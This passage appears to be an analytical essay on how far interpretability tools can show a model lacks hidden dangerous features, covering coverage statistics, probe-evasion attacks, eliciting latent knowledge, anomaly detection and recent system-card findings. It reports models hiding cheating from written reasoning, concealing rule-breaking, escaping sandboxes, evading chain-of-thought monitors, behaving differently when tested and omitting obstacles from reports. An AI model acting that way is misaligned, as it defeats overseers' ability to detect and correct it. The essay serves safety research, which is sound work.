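People who disagree about the prior probability of a hidden feature will still disagree after a clean result. With 60% coverage, a clean result divides the odds of such a feature by about 2.4, whatever the prior. Someone who began at 1% should end up at about 0.4%, and someone who began at 50% at about 30%.

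### Why coverage on known features may not carry over

The obvious source for the coverage figure is tests with planted behaviours, but detection rates in these tests have varied greatly with how researchers planted the behaviour. Sampling error alone is a serious problem. If a method found all of 14 planted behaviours, we could be 95% confident only that its coverage is at least 81%. Showing coverage of at least 95% with the same confidence would take 59 successes out of 59.

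That calculation assumes that the hidden feature in a real model is like a random draw from the planted ones. But researchers plant behaviours they have thought of, and they often improve their tools on similar behaviours. Suppose coverage is 95% for the kinds of dangerous feature that researchers know about and 5% for the kinds they don't, and the 10% prior is split evenly between the two. After a clean result, the probability of a hidden feature is about 5.3%, whereas using the measured coverage of 95% for both kinds would give 0.6%. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the kinds that researchers don't know about.

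Coverage should arguably carry over better than this, because an SAE favours common and large features whether or not people have names for them. A researcher could therefore measure coverage for known features at each level of frequency and apply the result to unknown features at the same level. This seems right for estimating whether the dictionary has an entry for a feature, but somebody still has to recognise what an unfamiliar entry means, and investigators with good evidence have often failed to do that.

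Coverage can also fall when someone optimises against the method. In 2024 Luke Bailey and colleagues attacked probes that detect harmful content in a model's activations. They searched for inputs that would make the model comply while producing activations that the probe would classify as harmless. These inputs often cut the probe's detection rate from 100% to 0%, while the model still complied 90% of the time. No model did this by itself, and the attackers could compute exactly how to evade the probe. But the coverage measured before the attack was no longer a guide to how much the probe would detect.

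### Listing every feature

One way to support the claim that an explanation includes every safety-relevant feature is to aim for an explanation that leaves nothing out. Nelson Elhage, Chris Olah and colleagues at Anthropic describe this hope in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). If researchers could list all of a model's features, they could make claims about every one of them, for example that none represents an intention to deceive.

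Most other checks, such as tests, cover only the inputs that somebody tried. A complete list of the model's features would avoid this limit because it would include everything the model can represent on any input, even features that nobody suspected. Little else seems able to justify a claim about all possible situations.

But the guarantee depends on the list being complete. If a model had 10 million features and a dictionary contained 99% of them, 100,000 would be missing, probably the rarest ones. Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees built on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly. Features that are harmless separately might also combine into something dangerous, so an overseer would need to understand how they interact.

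A developer might try to avoid this by running only the part of the model that the explanation covers, so that whatever it omits can't act. At present, this makes the model perform worse. When OpenAI researchers replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million entries in 2024, its language performance fell to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the compute. A dangerous feature could also survive in the exact strengths of dictionary entries whose labels look harmless.

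### High coverage or one layer of defence

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a less demanding case in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He hopes for something like a brain scan that is highly likely to find a wide range of problems, such as tendencies to deceive or seek power. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

Amodei's best argument is that internal evidence can be a check independent of training. Training rewards a model for appearing well-behaved, so good behaviour in tests is partly a product of the process the overseer wants to check. To keep this check independent, he warns against training models on the results of interpretability tools, or checking the results so often during development that they lose their value. OpenAI researchers reported a similar danger with written reasoning in 2025. When they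 penalised a model for writing about cheating, it learned to cheat without writing about it.

Meeting the 2027 goal would still leave a lot of risk. "Most" could mean 60% of problems, in which case a clean scan lowers a 10% risk to 4.5%. That is a useful reduction, but few people would board a plane with a 4.5% chance of crashing. A scan could also meet the goal and miss the worst problems.

Neel Nanda used to believe that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, but he argued against this view in 2025. He wrote that people rightly distrust behavioural tests because a deceptive model could pass them, but often don't scrutinise interpretability as closely. Current tools make errors, researchers have no ground truth to check the results against, and models seem to contain a long tail of messy special cases alongside their cleaner structure. A capable model might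 also learn to arrange its computations so that the tools can't read them. Nanda guesses that deception would be in the cleaner structure, but isn't sure.

He is most sceptical about proving a negative. He thinks researchers may be able to find evidence of a deceptive mechanism, but he doesn't see how they could know that they hadn't missed one, or whether understanding 99% of a model would be enough. He suggests roughly defining "highly reliable" as a 99.9% chance of preventing catastrophe. To show that a method catches 99.9% of planted behaviours, researchers would have to test it on about 3,000 of them without a miss.

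Nanda still wants interpretability to be one of several imperfect defences. To be useful in that role, a tool only needs to provide some signal that the other checks don't. For example, a probe that takes little compute can run on every conversation and send suspicious ones to a check that takes more. Song and colleagues organise their research priorities around the same principle, defence in depth.

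How much a portfolio of methods helps depends on how often the methods make the same errors. If two methods each have 60% coverage and 5% false alarms, and their errors are independent, two clean results lower a 10% risk to 1.9%. If they always miss the same features and raise the same false alarms, the risk falls only to 4.5%, the same as with one method. Two dictionaries trained with the same loss are probably closer to the second case. A dictionary and a behavioural test might be closer to independent, unless the model recognises the test and the dictionary lacks the relevant feature because that feature is rare.

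Amodei and Nanda both want interpretability used alongside other methods, so they disagree less about what to do next than their essays might suggest. They mainly disagree about how high coverage can get before very capable systems arrive. Nanda says he can't predict what large numbers of AI systems doing research might achieve, so his pessimism is about research done by people.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

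A method can also have perfect measured coverage and still fail when an overseer needs it. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center gave an example in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). An AI guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. A thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI's internal model includes the theft, because the AI needs this to predict what happens in the vault, but a person watching the video sees a diamond.

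The developers train a second network, the reporter, to read the AI's activations and answer questions such as "is the diamond still there?" They can mark its answers only in cases that people are able to judge. Two quite different reporters would get full marks:

- The direct translator finds what the AI represents about the diamond and reports it.
- The human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe and reports that.

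The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answer in every case that people judge correctly. When the thief fools the camera, the direct translator answers no and the human simulator answers yes. If researchers had measured coverage only on the cases they could grade, both reporters would have scored 100%.

NLAs have a version of this problem, because their warm start uses guesses made from the text. A verbalizer that kept making such guesses would describe what a careful reader would infer from a conversation, which is least informative when the target model represents something the reader couldn't infer. The later training for reconstruction discourages this but doesn't rule it out.

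Christiano and colleagues look for a training method that works even in the worst case. They propose a method, then try to describe a plausible situation in which it would produce a human simulator. For example, a developer could favour simpler reporters, hoping that direct translation is simpler than simulating a person. This fails if the AI's concepts are so unlike human ones that translating them is harder than simulating a person. The standard is strict, and real models may not present such difficult cases.

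Some evidence is more encouraging. Alex Mallen and colleagues (2023) trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes on the middle layers usually still tracked the right answer. The models' outputs became much worse at separating true statements from false ones when Bob was in the prompt, and the best probe recovered 89% of that loss, or 75% on questions harder than those used to train it. These models had first learned the right answers and then learned to misreport them, so they probably still contained a human-like representation of the truth. The result may not hold for models that represent facts no person could check.

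### Flagging what the ordinary explanation does not cover

Mechanistic anomaly detection, which Christiano proposed in 2022 as an approach to the same problem, doesn't require anyone to recognise a dangerous feature. It asks whether the model produced a new output for the same reasons as its ordinary outputs. The procedure has three steps:

1. Collect a trusted set of cases in which the model's behaviour appears to be fine.
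2. Find an explanation of how the model produces that behaviour. It can be a mathematical object that no person could read.
3. For each new output, check whether the explanation accounts for it, and flag the output if it doesn't.

The camera in the vault normally shows a diamond because there is one. If it shows a diamond because someone has put a picture of one in front of the camera, the usual explanation no longer accounts for the image, and the detector raises an alarm even if nobody had anticipated that trick.

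The method could also catch the code reviewer. Suppose logging is on throughout the trusted set, where the model approves changes because their tests pass. If it later approves failing code with logging off, passing tests can't explain the approval. The method would then alert the overseer when the model makes the dangerous decision, even if the overseer never suspected that logging affected its approvals.

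Nobody can yet compute full explanations of this kind for a large model, so experiments use statistical substitutes. A common one records a list of internal measurements v for each trusted case, computes their average μ and their covariance matrix Σ (how much they vary, separately and together), and gives a new case the score

d² = (v − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μ)

This is the squared distance from the average, in units of ordinary variation. With a single measurement that averages 2 and has a standard deviation of 0.5, a reading of 4 is four standard deviations away and scores 16.

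Mallen and colleagues applied a detector like this to their models, using probe outputs at different layers as the measurements. It scored an untruthful case higher than a truthful one 94% of the time. In 2023, Fabien Roger, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues built four text datasets to test a closely related task, detecting when all the measurements of an outcome look good because something has tampered with them. Their techniques beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but left clear room for improvement.

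These results are promising for a method that needs no examples of the bad behaviour, but a large distance shows only that something is unusual. If the code reviewer is given code in a new programming language, its activations may be far from the average even though its behaviour is harmless. A detector that flags 0.1% of harmless outputs would raise 1,000 false alarms in a million harmless reviews.

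The main objection is that it isn't clear what counts as the same reason. Suppose a model behaves well throughout the trusted set because it expects to be caught if it doesn't. One explanation of its good conduct is that it always chooses whatever serves its goals, given the chance of being caught. That explanation also covers its misbehavior when nobody is watching, so the detector doesn't flag it. Christiano answers that a good explanation of the trusted cases should rely on the fact that the model had no safe opportunity to misbehave. An output that comes from noticing such an opportunity would fall outside that explanation. This answer is plausible, but it depends on finding explanations that are specific in the right way.

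The trusted set may also already contain the bad behaviour. If logging is off in 0.1% of 100,000 trusted reviews and half of those involve failing code, the set includes about 50 approvals of failing code. Under an explanation that covers every case, these approvals will count as normal. The explanation doesn't have to be human-readable, so the overseer might never learn of them.

### What developers conclude from internal evidence

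Developers have begun, tentatively at first, to include interpretability in the assessments they publish before releasing a model. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that it had "experimented with" interpretability methods as part of the alignment assessment, its study of whether the model has harmful tendencies.

Two months later the company assessed Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Section 4a*, part of a third-party summary of the model's system card, internal tools regularly found representations of rule violation and concealment while the model was breaking rules, even when its written reasoning showed no sign of them. Anthropic found no coherent misaligned goals but didn't treat this as proof that there were none, and still considered the risks non-negligible. *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same summary, describes an automated search for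 transcripts with unusually strong feature activations. In one transcript, a feature labelled as guilt and shame over wrongdoing was active while the model proposed emptying files instead of deleting them. This is useful evidence of a problem, but such a search can flag only features in the dictionary.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes a more careful version of the argument from silence. It claims that the models are very unlikely to have unknown severe misalignment that is pervasive rather than limited to some contexts. This claim rests on the alignment assessment, experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, and the particular training that the models received. The report describes each of these four considerations alone as making such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so it needs the combination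 to reach "very unlikely". The combination adds less if the four could be wrong together. For instance, experience with earlier models presumably relies partly on earlier assessments having found any misalignment that was present.

For misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, the same report claims only that the expected harm is low. That caution is appropriate, because the code reviewer's logging exception belongs to this category. The report acknowledges that such misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than expected, and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. It also argues that other safeguards would probably limit the harm if these judgments were wrong.

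Behavioural evidence has since changed the overall rating. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low, citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, keeps the rating at low.

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, better evasion of chain-of-thought monitoring. The model was also more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. thezvi concludes that future Astra models will always recognise tests unless OpenAI changes its approach, a stronger claim than the quoted findings support.

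The same problem affects the evidence on Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low, based on interpretability, monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and external testing. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But it also said it suspected it was being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The lower figure could reflect better conduct, better recognition of tests, or both.

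Internal evidence could help separate these possibilities. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from Anthropic's automated audits, and a judge then scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal readouts connect the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1.

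The system card defines a score of 1 as meaning that the state is "absent from the readouts". The state could still be present in the model. If the readouts miss some cases, the true share could be higher than 43%, but it could be lower if the judge sees connections that aren't there.

cheema objects that the card says little or nothing about how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, either in direction or in size. The objection is fair, because an overseer can't correct a test result for an effect of unknown size. Developers can run the relevant experiment. When Anthropic suppressed internal representations of being tested in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, misaligned behaviour became more common in some of its tests.
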